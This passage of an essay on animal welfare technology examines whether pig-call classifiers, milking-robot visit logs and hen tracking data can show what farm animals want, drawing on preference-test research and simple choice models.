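In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, Dawkins proposes testing what the animals want before building any algorithm, which would prevent this. Eye temperature and stress hormones fail her test. Pig grunts do better because they differ on average between rewarding and punishing situations, but the two kinds overlap so much that Dawkins considers them unreliable for now. She cites Friel, Kunc and colleagues (2019), who note in *Positive and negative contexts predict duration of pig vocalisations* that clear indicators of positive valence are still rare.

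One reason is that arousal is easier to detect than valence. Neethirajan (2022) points out in *Affective State Recognition in Livestock* that many existing measures respond to arousal but do not accurately measure valence. Briefer and colleagues suspect that one of their own measures, the noisiness of a call, reflected the pigs' high arousal during castration and slaughter, and they advise against relying on it for valence.

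Dawkins expects machine learning to help, either by detecting distinctions that people miss or by combining calls with other behaviour. The 2022 network may be an example of the first. But training can only improve a network's ability to reproduce the labels, not show whether the labels match what the pigs themselves find positive or negative.

Whether pigs avoid castration hardly needs testing. Their preference between the two Norwegian arenas does, and an experimenter could have tested it fairly easily by opening both and letting each pair choose. Briefer and colleagues describe no such test. Dawkins warns that a list of good and bad situations based on the animals' own choices may differ from the one well-meaning people would draw up.

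Recent evidence suggests that this matters most for mild situations. *Can people hear how a pig feels?* (Agrarforschung Schweiz, 2026) describes two experiments with more than 2,000 clips from an online database of pig calls, apparently the one that Briefer and colleagues published. In the first, 224 people sorted 40 clips into groups that they defined themselves. People with and without experience of pigs produced nearly the same groups, which closely matched the patterns that a neural network found in the spectrograms. So pig calls contain a structure that both people and computers can detect.

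In the second experiment, 159 people tried to match each of 25 clips to one of 18 recording situations, then rated how positive or negative each clip sounded. They picked the right situation 8.0% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. Leaving out neutral answers, their ratings agreed with the database's valence labels 60.1% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from extreme situations such as castration, restraint and fighting, and it disappeared when the researchers removed those. Listeners even rated calls from the barren pen slightly more positive, on average, than calls from the pen with straw.

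This leaves the labels for those two pens with little support from human listeners, and a network that reproduces them may be using something other than the pigs' feelings. The calls may still contain the information, because a network may detect differences that people can't hear, and the result doesn't show that pigs like bare concrete. The researchers recommend acoustic monitoring mainly for acute problems, such as aggression or a piglet trapped under the sow. For broader uses, they want validation against independent evidence of the animal's experience.

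That evidence will always be indirect. Gómez and colleagues describe three kinds of gold standard for farm technology: a human observer, another tool with a known record, and a planned experiment that changes the animal's behaviour or condition. A developer can check a fever-detecting thermal camera against a thermometer, but no comparable instrument measures a pig's mental state, and there may never be one. Researchers have to infer that state from behaviour, physiology and choices, each of which can mislead. Neethirajan notes that farm animals' passing emotions have no scientifically validated benchmarks, and that the established welfare indicators all indicate poor welfare.

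### The claim about outdoor pigs

In October 2024, VOA's *AI decodes oinks and grunts to keep pigs happy in Danish study*, a Reuters story, reported that the algorithm showed that pigs on outdoor, free-range or organic farms made fewer stress calls than conventionally raised pigs. The Star's *AI decodes oinks and grunts to keep pigs happy* (2024) made the same claim. The researchers told Reuters that a finished version could be used to label farms for shoppers. Elodie Mandel-Briefer, who co-leads the work, described an app that would translate "what their pigs are saying in terms of emotions".

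The claim is plausible, but the Reuters story doesn't name a paper, give the number of farms or pigs, or explain how the researchers counted the calls. The 2022 study can't be the source because it compared situations, not farms. It is unclear whether anyone has published the data, so the claim is only weakly supported.

Comparing indoor and outdoor pigs fairly would be hard. Pigs in a field spread out, and a microphone that picks up every squeal in a pen may miss most of those across a paddock. Wind and the lack of echoing walls would also change the recordings, so a network trained indoors might mistake positive outdoor calls for negative ones, or the reverse. Even an accurate count of stress calls would measure only how often things go wrong, not whether the outdoor pigs got anything good from the soil.

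### When calls could compare housing

The researchers have a good reply to the complaint about labels. If pig calls change with valence in the same way everywhere, the training situations only calibrate the model, and it can classify calls from a field as well as calls from a pen. Similarly, a thermometer calibrated in ice water and boiling water can measure the temperature of a bath.

Call length is the best candidate for such a signal. Briefer and colleagues found that both grunts and squeals were shorter in positive situations, with valence explaining 27% of the variation in length for low-pitched calls and 30% for high-pitched calls. They cite the same pattern in wild boars and in studies that held arousal constant, so it probably isn't specific to commercial barns or caused by arousal.

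A thermometer can be calibrated at two fixed points because its liquid expands steadily between them. Nobody has shown that pigs' calls keep getting shorter as conditions improve from concrete to straw to soil. The calls might differ between pain and comfort but not change as comfort increases, which would fit what the human listeners heard.

Researchers could start testing this with existing recordings by leaving both Norwegian arenas out of the training data and checking whether the network rates calls from the straw arena as more positive than calls from the concrete one. A random split can't test this, because it leaves examples of every large category in the training set. Success would show that the signal carries over to a situation the network was never trained on, though it would still be the researchers who judged straw to be better.

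To learn which surface pigs prefer, researchers would need animals with long experience of concrete, straw and soil. They could let these pigs choose between the surfaces, or make them work for access, and separately record their calls on each. A judgement bias test, which measures whether an animal treats an ambiguous cue as promising or threatening, could provide another check on mood. A network trained on other pigs would then have to rank the surfaces in the same order as these pigs' choices did. The rankings would have to match even when the pigs were equally excited on all three surfaces, since a pig that has just reached a field may be noisy simply because it is excited.

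If the network passed, the researchers could use it on indoor and outdoor farms that were not in its training data. They would have to correct for microphone range and count calls per pig per hour. The results would put indoor and outdoor farms on the same scale and could support a welfare label on bacon.

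## Milking robots and what cows' visits reveal

A milking robot's software logs every visit a cow makes, but the log does not necessarily show what she wants. It can seem to, because each cow walks to the machine by herself, several times a day. The log also seems to remove the need to decide which situations count as positive, a decision required when training a pig-call classifier.

Farmers have used milking robots commercially since the early 1990s, first in the Netherlands, and by 2021 nearly 27% of Finnish dairy farms had them, according to Kaarlenkaski, who did fieldwork on such farms. A herd of 60 cows that each visit the robot three times a day produces about 65,000 logged visits a year.

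### What the robot records

When a cow steps into the robot's stall, an antenna reads her tag and the software looks up when she was last there. If she is due for milking, pellets of energy-rich feed (concentrate) drop into a trough. While she eats, a mechanical arm cleans her teats and attaches a cup to each one. The cups come off as the milk stops flowing, and the exit gate opens. If she has come back too soon, the gate opens at once and she usually gets no pellets. The software records her identity, the time, her milk yield, the pellets she received and whether the robot milked her.

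The log therefore shows that the cow came, but not why. *Relative motivations of dairy cows to attend a voluntary automatic milking system* (Prescott, Mottram and Webster, 2018), a 1997 conference abstract later put online, suggests several reasons. The cow's full udder may be uncomfortable, she may have an urge to suckle a calf that she transfers to the machine, or she may just want the food. The question mattered to the engineers because cows milked three or more times a day give 10% to 15% more milk, and a robot might not pay for itself unless cows came that often. If cows badly wanted to be milked, farmers wouldn't have to attract them with food.

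### Milking or pellets

*Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze* (Prescott, 1998) reports four experiments that separate cows' motivation to be milked from their motivation to eat. In the first two, six high-yielding and six low-yielding cows came to a fork in a passage five times a day and could choose whether to be milked. The high yielders chose milking 3.3 times a day on average and the low yielders 2.1 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cows choosing at random would have averaged 2.5. But the choices ranged from never to all five times, so some cows may like being milked while others avoid it, which the averages would not show.

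In the third experiment, six high-yielding cows could choose either milking or a third of a kilogram of pellets, and they chose the pellets every time.

In the fourth, twelve cows could visit a real robot for 15 hours a day. Without pellets, the high yielders came for 1.2 milkings a day and the low yielders for 0.8. When the robot also dispensed pellets, the high yielders came for 4.0 and the low yielders for 1.6, though only the high yielders' increase was significant. If we take the averages at face value, the pellets account for 2.8 of the high yielders' 4.0 milkings, or 70%.

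With six cows in each group, that percentage is very rough, and an early robot may have been uncomfortable enough to deter some of them. Still, farmers' later practice fits Prescott's conclusion that cows are only weakly motivated to be milked and that robots will probably need food to attract them. EU CAP Network (2024) describes pellets in the robot as standard practice and an extra incentive to visit, even though their cost reduces the profits of robotic farms.

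A visit is evidence that a cow wanted milking plus pellets more than anything else she could have done at that moment. If every visit brings both, no amount of visit data can show how much she values either one. Prescott could tell how much cows valued each only by offering them separately.

The timing of visits is also hard to interpret. Trevor DeVries, who studies how dairy cows feed, told AgriNews (2023) that milkings peak when the farmer delivers fresh feed, with smaller peaks when someone pushes the feed back within reach. A cow that comes to the robot at six in the morning may have come because the feed delivery woke the herd.

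DeVries wants farmers to spread milkings over the whole day so that cows spend less time waiting. Queues also make it harder to infer what a cow wants from how often she visits. One robot typically serves about 60 cows, which leaves each cow at most 24 minutes a day. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that animals may fight over electronic feeders, and that low-ranking ones may end up fearful and thin. A timid cow that visits the robot twice a day may want to go more often but be unable to get past the others.

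### Free and directed traffic

How much a visit reveals also depends on the barn's layout. With free traffic, which the robot manufacturer Lely describes in its *Concept of robotic milking*, cows can move around the barn as they like. With directed traffic, one-way gates make a cow pass the robot, or a gate that can send her there, on her way to something else. Prescott, Mottram and Webster (2021) describe a layout in which cows have to go through the robot to reach food.

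In a barn like that, a hungry cow has to enter the robot to reach her feed, whether or not she wants milking or pellets. She might make the same four visits a day as a cow in a free-traffic barn, but her visits would mostly reflect her need to eat.

Free traffic makes visits more informative, but some cows then come too rarely and the farmer has to fetch them. Unless someone marks the fetched visits in the log, they look the same as voluntary ones, and the cows that least want to go to the robot could have normal visit counts.

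### How a robot farm produces willing cows

Ethicists who have studied Dutch robot farms argue that milking robots help to form the desire to be milked that they record. In a conventional parlour, people milk the whole herd together, usually twice a day, so the question of whether a particular cow wants to be milked at a given time doesn't come up. A robot works only if each cow leaves the group and comes by herself. Cows have to learn to do this, and farmers have to learn to let them decide when to come while keeping them productive. Farmers change the feed, the gates and sometimes the herd until enough cows come. People also start to talk about the cow's freedom to choose as part of good farming, which they had little reason to do before.

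A herd's average number of visits to the robot can also rise without any cow becoming keener on it, because farmers may remove the cows that visit least. Tuyttens and colleagues note that animals that don't quickly learn to use automatic milking or feeding systems may go hungry or have to leave the herd. One British farmer described weeding out "lazy" cows that only wanted milking once a day. Suppose that 80 cows in a herd of 100 visit three times a day and the other 20 visit once, for an average of 2.6 visits. If the farmer sells the 20, the average rises to 3.0.

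I think the argument is right about selection and training, but it doesn't show that the resulting desire is fake.

A cow that has learned to expect pellets does want them, but visit logs from the cows that remain in the herd are poor evidence that robots suit cows in general.

In *Re-capturing bovine life*, Holloway used interviews with farmers and observations on farms to examine the promise that robots give cows freedom. He describes the robots' claimed benefits as contested. Neethirajan is more hopeful in the review *Agency in Livestock Farming* (2025). He defines animal agency as the capacity to make informed choices and exert control over one's surroundings, and includes voluntary milking among the systems that could support it. He also argues that technology should expand what animals can do.

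The robot only partly meets that standard. It gives a cow more control over when she is milked, but it doesn't give her anywhere new to go. It may even take away pasture, since Tuyttens and colleagues say that robots promote zero-grazing systems, in which cows never go out to graze. A cow that has never seen a field can't make an informed choice about it. Tuyttens and colleagues add that robots disrupt cows' natural tendency to do things at the same time.

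### Why barn data can't put a value on pasture

Suppose a developer wants to use records from a closed barn to estimate how much cows would like to go outside. A standard tool is the logit model, which economists use to study choices such as how people travel to work. It gives each option j a utility u_j, a number for how strongly the option attracts the cow. If C is the choice set, the probability that she picks j is:

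P(j | C) = exp(u_j) / sum of exp(u_k) over every option k in C

The exponential turns each utility into a positive weight, and the probability that the cow chooses an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options open to her.

Suppose a cow makes 1,000 moves in a barn, of which 100 are to the robot, 400 to the feed fence and 500 to the cubicles. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can give the robot a weight of 1 (a utility of 0). The feed then has a weight of 4 (a utility of 1.39) and the cubicles a weight of 5 (a utility of 1.61). These values reproduce the proportions of her choices exactly.

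Now give pasture a weight of w. The gate was shut for all 1,000 moves, so pasture was never in C, and w never enters the calculation. But if someone opens the gate, the model predicts that she will go to pasture on w / (10 + w) of her moves:

| Assumed utility of pasture | Weight w | Predicted robot, feed and cubicle shares, gate shut | Predicted pasture share, gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 10%, 40%, 50% | 5% |
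| 2.30 | 10 | 10%, 40%, 50% | 50% |
| 4.50 | 90 | 10%, 40%, 50% | 90% |

All three versions fit the barn data perfectly but disagree about whether the cow wants to go out. Statisticians say the utility of pasture is not identified. A million more moves in the same barn would make the estimates for feed and cubicles more precise but wouldn't help estimate the utility of pasture. A Bayesian model, which starts from an assumed range of values and updates it with data, would produce an estimate for pasture, but that estimate would just be the starting assumption.

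The logit model is too simple for real cows. It implies that opening the gate would reduce visits to the robot, the feed and the cubicles by the same proportion. But a field offers food and somewhere to lie, so it would probably draw cows away from the feed fence and cubicles more than from the robot. More flexible models can allow for this, but they lack the same data.

If a cow stands at the closed gate and bellows, we can infer something about what she wants only by also assuming something about what the bellowing means. A cow that has never been through the gate has no particular reason to bellow at it.

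Ecologists run into a similar limit when they study which habitats wild animals prefer. They often calculate a selection ratio:

selection ratio = share of use / share of availability

If a deer spends 30% of its time in woodland that covers 10% of its range, the ratio of use to availability is 3, meaning it spends three times as long there as it would if it spread its time evenly across its range. A ratio of 0 means that the deer could have used a habitat and never did. For a cow in a closed barn, pasture has zero use and zero availability, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Software that replaces the undefined value with 0 would make the cow appear to avoid pasture she could not reach. Adding the same small number to the top and bottom, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, would give a ratio of 1 and make her appear indifferent to it.

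### Predicting from features

The developer can reasonably reply that a model of house prices can value a house that has never been on the market, using what buyers pay for bedrooms and gardens. A model of cows could likewise describe each place by its features, estimate how much each feature adds to utility, and add up the values of a field's features.

This works for features that varied in the data. Suppose some cubicles have sand and others have rubber mats, and cows choose sand twice as often when both are equally easy to reach. Sand then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to a cubicle's utility. If the developer treats this as the value of a soft surface, the model can apply it to a soft field.

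But no place in the barn has living grass, so the model multiplies the value of grazing by zero for every option, and any value fits the data equally well. The same is true of open sky, because every place in the barn has a roof. The roof adds or subtracts the same amount for every option, which cancels out of the probabilities.

When the data provide no evidence about a feature, many fitting methods pull its coefficient to zero or drop the feature. The model would then rate a field much like a sand cubicle with some feed nearby. That prediction could be right by luck, but the model would ignore grass and sky because of a software default rather than the cows' behavior.

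### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more ambitious way to infer goals. It searches for a reward function, a score for each situation or action, that would explain an agent's behaviour over time. This could help explain why a cow walks past the feed fence and queues at the robot, because the method can account for her waiting now to get pellets later.

When Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, he mentioned models of human and animal behaviour as a possible application, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) cites two animal studies from 2018, one on filling gaps in animals' tracks and the other on identifying their behavioural strategies. There don't seem to be any published applications to farm animals, although a small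 one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Inverse reinforcement learning would not solve the pasture problem anyway. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls it "famously" underspecified, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever the cow does, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers add assumptions to rule out such answers. They also usually have to supply a description of the environment, and a description of a closed barn includes no pasture. The reward for grazing is then as unconstrained as w was in the logit model.

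An animal's behavior also depends on what it believes, which makes it harder to infer what it wants. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes a method that tries to infer both from how an animal forages. A cow that ignores an unlocked gate may dislike the field, or she may think the gate is still locked. Watching her after she has found out that it opens would help to show which.

### When researchers opened the gate

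Finding out whether cows want pasture requires offering it to them. Few farms in the United States provide such data, because fewer than 5% of the country's about 10 million lactating cows have access to pasture during the grazing season, according to *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues, 2017).

Earlier studies had found that cows with a free choice typically stay indoors during the day, especially in hot and humid weather, but spend most of the night on pasture. That preference could be trivial, so von Keyserlingk and colleagues measured its strength with a weighted gate, similar to the one cows pushed to reach a brush. The reasoning comes from economics and was adapted for animal welfare by Dawkins in 1983. If an animal keeps working for something as the effort required increases, its demand is inelastic and the thing is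 probably important to it. If it soon gives up, the thing is more of a luxury.

The researchers used 22 pregnant Holstein cows late in lactation. The cows first learned to push open a gate to reach fresh feed, starting about an hour and a half after milking, when cows are especially keen to eat. The gate started with a 7 kg weight, and the researchers added 7 kg a day until a cow failed in two sessions in a row. They then moved the gate to lead to a pasture 12 metres from the barn, where the cows had already spent five days. Throughout the pasture test, the cows had free access to the same fresh feed indoors, so hunger is an unlikely explanation for their pushing.

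The heaviest weight cows pushed averaged 31 kg for pasture and 37 kg for feed, and 59% of cows pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed. The difference between the averages was not significant, but the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 kg in favour of pasture to 13 kg in favour of feed, so cows may well value the feed somewhat more. Even so, it is impressive that pasture came close, because the researchers had chosen fresh feed after milking as a gold standard for something cows want very much and had expected pasture to fall short of it.

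Cows pushed up to 29 kg on average for pasture after the evening milking, but only 24 kg in the morning. In the evening their demand for pasture was indistinguishable from their demand for feed, but in the morning it was clearly lower, so the paper's title fits the evenings better. The researchers suspect that the sun makes cows uncomfortably hot during the day, and expect a smaller difference in winter.

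So pasture doesn't have a single utility. If the cow in the logit example went out on half of her moves on a summer night, w would be 10. If she went out on a tenth of them on a hot afternoon, w would be about 1.1. A developer who tested only in the afternoon would conclude that she cared about pasture roughly as much as she cared about the robot.

### What cows want about being outside

Pasture, like milking plus pellets, combines several possible attractions: grass to eat, soft ground, space, fresh air and a view. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues suggest comparing outdoor areas with and without grazing to find out what attracts cows. In *Dairy cow preference for different types of outdoor access*, Smid, Weary and colleagues addressed part of this question by letting cows choose at night between pasture and an outdoor sand pack. They describe cows' preference for being outside as partial,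 which is consistent with cows going in and out depending on the conditions.

Novelty can also distort the choice. *Daytime summer access to pasture vs. free-stall barn in dairy cows*, a case study in eastern Canada, dealt with this by using a herd with year-round experience of the outdoors. The researchers offered the same fresh-cut forage and haylage in the barn and on the pasture, so the cows didn't have to choose between better food and a better place. Rearing can influence choices too, as experiments with laying hens show more clearly.

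In the gate experiment, all the cows did the feed test first, so practice could have affected the comparison. They were also late in lactation, and cows at peak yield might put more effort into reaching feed. The cows had five days to become familiar with the pasture, so the results don't show what a cow with no outdoor experience would do. They also don't show whether cows would walk half a kilometre to a muddy field.

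Robot logs have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They cover thousands of cows on working farms for years, in all weather, but usually only with the options inside the barn. Farms that combine robots with grazing could provide the same coverage with pasture as an option. Some use a gate that reads each cow's tag and lets her out only if the robot has milked her recently. If the software also recorded when the gate would have opened for her, researchers could include pasture in the choice set at those times and estimate its utility from ordinary farm data.

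The robot visits would need a different interpretation, though. Where milking gives a cow access to the field, she may go to the robot because she wants to go outside.

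## Tracked laying hens and the effect of rearing on choice

On a free-range egg farm, hens live in a shed and can reach an outdoor area, called the range, through small doors (pop holes) that stay open for most of the day. A hen that stays inside may prefer the shed, but she may also be afraid of the range or never have learned to use it, because she may be four or five months old before she first sees it. Australian farmers typically rear pullets (young hens) indoors because of vaccination schedules, health risks and the design of their sheds, as Campbell, Dyall and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rearing Enrichments Affected Ranging Behavior in Free-Range Laying Hens*.

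### Leg bands and backpacks

Most studies of individual hens use radio-frequency identification. Each hen wears a leg band with a microchip, and antennas at the pop hole read the chip as she walks over them. With an antenna on each side, the order of the readings shows whether she went out or came in. Antennas can also go inside an aviary, a shed with stacked platforms. *Characterising Free-Range Layer Flocks Using Unsupervised Cluster Analysis* tagged 3,125 hens in each of three commercial flocks and fitted antennas to their three-tier aviaries.

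This method locates a hen only when she passes an antenna. An ultra-wideband tag lets researchers follow a bird across the floor, because it sends out short radio pulses that receivers around the building use to work out its position. The tag needs a battery, so the bird usually carries it in a backpack. *Large variation in the movement of individual broiler chickens* describes using such a system to track 24 broilers in a commercial house, which was mapped into 100 zones, each about four metres square. The researchers chose only broilers that walked well, so the results may not apply to lame birds. Both kinds of tag are mainly research tools. Dawkins and Rowe (2020), in *Poultry welfare monitoring*, say that fitting and retrieving tags for a whole commercial flock would be a major logistical problem.

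Backpacks can also change the behaviour that researchers want to record. Buijs, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioural and physiological responses of laying hens to automated monitoring equipment*, first tried stretchy vests and plastic cases in contrasting colours. Some hens ran away in apparent panic. Several days later, other hens were still chasing and attacking the tagged ones, which isolated themselves in nest boxes or on perches. A tracking system would have recorded a lot of time in nest boxes, which researchers could have mistaken for a preference.

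The researchers then made a smaller backpack, weighing about 50 g and matching the hens' colour, and tested it on 20 birds, each of which spent a week with it and a week without. Just after the fitting, back in the home pen, the median hen spent 43% of her time preening, compared with none without the backpack, and stopped foraging. Two days later the differences were slight, mainly extra pecking at the equipment. *Monitoring Welfare of Individual Broiler Chickens* reports that broilers also usually take a day or two to adapt to devices under 5% of their body weight. So researchers should at least discard the first two days of data.

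A week is still a short test for a tag that a hen may wear for months. Tuyttens and colleagues describe an ultra-wideband harness for chickens that changed the birds' behaviour at first and injured them later. A new design solved both problems, but red mites then colonised it, and the chickens needed frequent treatment.

Radio-frequency antennas seem to cause less trouble. *Assessing Activity and Location of Individual Laying Hens in Large Groups* cites a study in which hens used a pop hole equally often whether its antenna was on or off. Another study compared video from before and after a tracking system was installed and found no change in ranging.

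### How many hens go out

Head counts have generally suggested that less than half of a free-range flock uses the range. But a head count can't show whether half the hens are always outside or every hen is outside half the time.

In *Individual Ranging Behaviour Patterns in Commercial Free-Range Layers*, Larsen, Cronin and colleagues (2017) tagged about 450 hens in each of two Australian flocks of about 18,000. Equipment failures and lost tags left them with 13 days of data on 353 hens in flock A and 10 days on 309 hens in flock B.

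| Share of tracked hens that went out | Flock A (41 weeks old, winter) | Flock B (63 weeks old, spring) |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 68.6% | 82.2% |
| On some days | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Never | 14.4% | 2.9% |

The hens that used the range averaged about three and a half hours a day outside in flock A and three hours in flock B, out of roughly eight hours available. Someone counting hens at a typical moment would therefore have seen fewer than half of either flock outside, although most hens went out every day.

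"Outside" includes a roofed veranda with a concrete floor and straw, where the hens spent half of their outdoor time. The share of hens that never went out was about five times as high in flock A as in flock B. But the flocks differed in age and season, and only flock B had perches, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

Campbell and colleagues tracked hens for much longer, from 25 to 64 weeks of age. They reared 1,386 hens indoors, then moved them to nine pens, each with two pop holes to an outdoor range. Only 39 hens (3%) never went out. In the last ten weeks, 98 hens stayed in every day, so 59 of these must have gone out earlier and then stopped.

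A hen's early ranging was a poor guide to her later ranging, so classifying hens on the first two weeks alone would have put many in the wrong group. The rank correlation between ranging at 25 to 27 weeks and at 55 to 64 weeks was only 0.30 to 0.46, where 1 means the hens kept exactly the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. From 31 weeks onwards, however, the order by hours outside barely changed from one period to the next, with correlations of at least 0.90.

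### Why a hen might stay in

A hen that never crosses the antennas leaves no record at the pop hole, whatever her reason. Other observations could help to tell the possible reasons apart:

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She prefers the shed | She knows the range, can reach it easily and shows no fear there, but soon goes back in |
| She is afraid of the range | She approaches the pop hole and turns back, or goes out more once there is cover overhead |
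| She cannot get there | She goes out once the door is wider, the crowd around it is thinner or an injury has healed |
| She has not learned to use it | She starts going out by herself after someone has put her outside a few times |

Researchers routinely discard some of this evidence. Campbell and colleagues used software that removed unpaired readings, such as those from a hen that sits in the pop hole without going through. Larsen and colleagues removed visits shorter than ten seconds, partly to exclude hens that turned back immediately. Both rules make sense for measuring time outside, but a hen that comes to the door every morning and turns round probably has a different reason for staying in from one that never comes near it. Researchers could keep these readings in a separate file with almost no extra work.

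There is some evidence that fear keeps hens indoors. *Relationship between Range Use and Fearfulness in Free-Range Hens* found that, among 135 hens selected for their different ranging patterns, those that went out were less fearful. But the hens were about 62 weeks old when tested, so they may have stayed indoors because they were timid, or become timid because they experienced so little indoors. Testing pullets before the pop holes first open would help to separate these possibilities. This could be done with the test in *An attention bias test to assess anxiety states in laying hens*, which measures how strongly an animal attends to a possible threat.

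A frightened hen does want to be indoors, in a sense, and under Dawkins's definition of welfare she may have what she wants. Her reason still matters to the farmer, because rearing the next flock differently might help if the hens are afraid, while there may be nothing to fix if they just prefer the shed.

### A cage or an outside run

Dawkins met the same problem in the 1970s when she asked whether hens minded living in battery cages. In experiments reported in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977), she put a hen in a corridor with a battery cage at one end and an outside run at the other. The hen could see both from the middle and walk into either.

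Hens that had been living outdoors consistently chose the run. Dawkins recalls in her 1985 essay *The Scientific Basis for Assessing Suffering in Animals* that most hens from battery cages also chose it the first time. A few walked into the cage instead, probably because they were used to it and the run was so new that they didn't seem to know what it was. After only a few minutes' experience of the run, they chose it too by their second or third try.

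If Dawkins had tested each hen only once, she would have recorded some of them as preferring a battery cage. The 1977 abstract describes the influence of prior experience as strong, which suggests a larger effect than the essay's "few" hens. Either way, the hens changed their minds quickly, which is encouraging because it means an animal's history doesn't always fix its choices.

In the same paper, hens that could move freely between a battery cage and a large indoor pen with wood shavings showed no preference. Dawkins found this surprising and suggested that the hens may not have regarded the two as different enough. The result shows only how the cage compared with that pen. It doesn't show that hens don't mind cages, and hens clearly preferred the run to the same cage.

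A hen's history may also matter less for some choices than for others. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins found that hens chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens*, which appears to summarise this experiment, reports that preferences did not differ significantly between hens from battery cages and hens kept outdoors. With only 16 birds, though, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

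### Hens reared without perches

A few minutes of experience can teach a hen what a run is, but may not give her a skill she didn't develop as a chick. Gunnarsson, Yngvesson and colleagues (2000), in *Rearing without early access to perches impairs the spatial skills*, reared 15 chicks with perches and 15 without. All the birds had perches from eight weeks of age, and by 15 weeks all were roosting on them at night. Sensors on the perches would probably have shown little difference between the groups by then.

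At 16 weeks, the researchers took ten birds from each group, withheld food for 15 hours before each test, and timed how long each bird took to reach food on a raised wire tier:

1. The food was on a tier 40 cm above the ground.
2. The food was at 80 cm, with the 40 cm tier still there as a step.
3. The food was at 80 cm, with no step.
4. The food was at 160 cm, with the 80 cm tier as a step.

Both groups did equally well in the 40 cm test. As the task got harder, the birds reared without perches took longer or did not reach the food at all. Because the groups did equally well at 40 cm, the researchers argue that the later difference was probably not physical, and that the birds reared without perches were worse at working out a route through three-dimensional space. That seems plausible, but a 40 cm jump may be too easy to reveal weak muscles or poor balance. With ten birds per group, the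 test could also have missed a modest difference.

For inferring preferences, it matters less whether the problem was in the brain or in the legs. We can assume that a hen that had gone 15 hours without food wanted to eat, even if she didn't reach the tier. But if the tier had held a nest box instead of food, a tracking system would have recorded that she never used it, and a reader could easily have concluded that she didn't want it.

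In her 1985 essay, Dawkins proposed that animals suffer if they lack something they would work hard to obtain, given the opportunity. A hen that doesn't know how to reach a perch doesn't really have that opportunity.

The birds in the perch experiment may have missed a critical period, a stage of development in which an experience has effects that later experience cannot fully replace. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers tested the birds at only one age, and the birds might have caught up later. Campbell and colleagues cite a study in which hens from aviaries made better use of the height of their new pens than hens from cages, but only for the first four weeks. MacLachlan and colleagues repeat the advice to avoid such problems by rearing hens in the kind of housing where they will later lay.

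### A changed upbringing and ranging months later

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether rearing affects ranging. For the first 16 weeks, one group of chicks had only litter on the floor. Another also had novel objects, such as balls, brooms and buckets, which the researchers changed every week. A third group had H-shaped perching structures, 60 cm high, with some solid sides. All the hens then moved to the same kind of pen and first got access to the range at 25 weeks.

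Until 31 weeks of age, the groups spent similar amounts of time outside. From then until the end of the study, the hens reared with structures spent the most time on the range. The hens reared with novel objects made the fewest visits, although the researchers had expected them to be the best prepared for going outside.

The researchers suggest that the structures may have made hens better at finding their way around or helped them manage encounters with other hens, but they don't know. The evidence for the effect is also weaker than one would expect from a study of 1,386 hens. Each treatment had only three pens, and the analysis of ranging treated every hen as independent, although hens in the same pen can influence one another. Some of the differences between treatments may therefore have come from the pens rather than from how the hens were reared.

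Other experiments have had mixed results. Campbell and colleagues cite an earlier one in which enrichment during the first three weeks of life slightly reduced the time hens later spent outside. *Welfare issues and potential solutions for laying hens* cites another in which enriched birds visited the range more often in the first four weeks of access. Even outdoor access during rearing increased later ranging in only some studies. Rearing probably affects how much hens range, but nobody can yet predict from a description of a rearing shed whether its hens will range more.

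### What months of tracking can show

In response to worries about unfamiliar options, Dawkins said that computers can track animals' choices for months. In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, she adds that such records show how choices change with the time of day and with age, and help when an animal wants something but then doesn't like it.

The hen studies support her on each of these points. Campbell and colleagues saw the number of hens outside rise over the first two weeks, and ranging kept increasing for months, as it should if the hens were growing more familiar with the range. The 59 hens that tried the range and later stopped may have wanted to go out and then not liked it. Range use also varied with time of day, with hens in Larsen and colleagues' flock A averaging 45 minutes on the range between 1 and 2 pm but 28 minutes between 3 and 4 pm. A study that ended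 six weeks after the pop holes opened would have missed the effect of the perching structures on time outside.

But in a long record, changes in the hens can also be hard to separate from changes in what they are offered. When Campbell and colleagues first opened the pop holes, grass covered about 90% of the range, but it was gone within eight weeks. Hens that stopped going out may have lost interest in the outdoors, or they may have liked grass and found only dirt. Ranging also fell towards the end of the study, when the hens were oldest and the weather was hottest. To separate age from season, researchers would have to track flocks that hatched at different times of year.

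We also learn little from more data on hens that never go out. The 39 hens that always stayed in had access to the range, but their roughly 9,000 hen-days in the analysis include no visits to it. Because these hens never became familiar with the range, their records can't show how familiarity would have affected their choices.

A stable pattern isn't proof of an informed preference either. After 31 weeks, each hen's place in the order was very steady, but how long hens spent outside seems to have depended partly on whether they had grown up with a few perching structures. Campbell and colleagues could see this only because they had reared the groups differently. On a commercial farm where all the pullets grow up in the same shed, years of tracking would not reveal this effect.

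Researchers could learn more by combining long records with Dawkins's older method. They could rear some pullets with early outdoor access and others indoors, test them all for fear before the pop holes open, and put half of each group outside for several short sessions. If the sessions made the indoor-reared hens range as much as the others, these hens had probably only lacked familiarity. If the sessions made no difference and the outdoor-reared hens still ranged more, early rearing would have had an effect that brief later experience could not reverse. If some calm, healthy hens in every group knew the range well and still stayed in, that would be good evidence that they prefer the shed.

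## Sensors on sows in farrowing crates

A sow that can't build a nest may still produce a lot of data, unlike a hen that never leaves the shed and so is never recorded at the pop hole. On the day before she farrows (gives birth), the sow moves far more than usual, even in a crate too narrow to turn round in. Developers use this rise in activity to predict when the first piglet will be born.

### The crate and the nest

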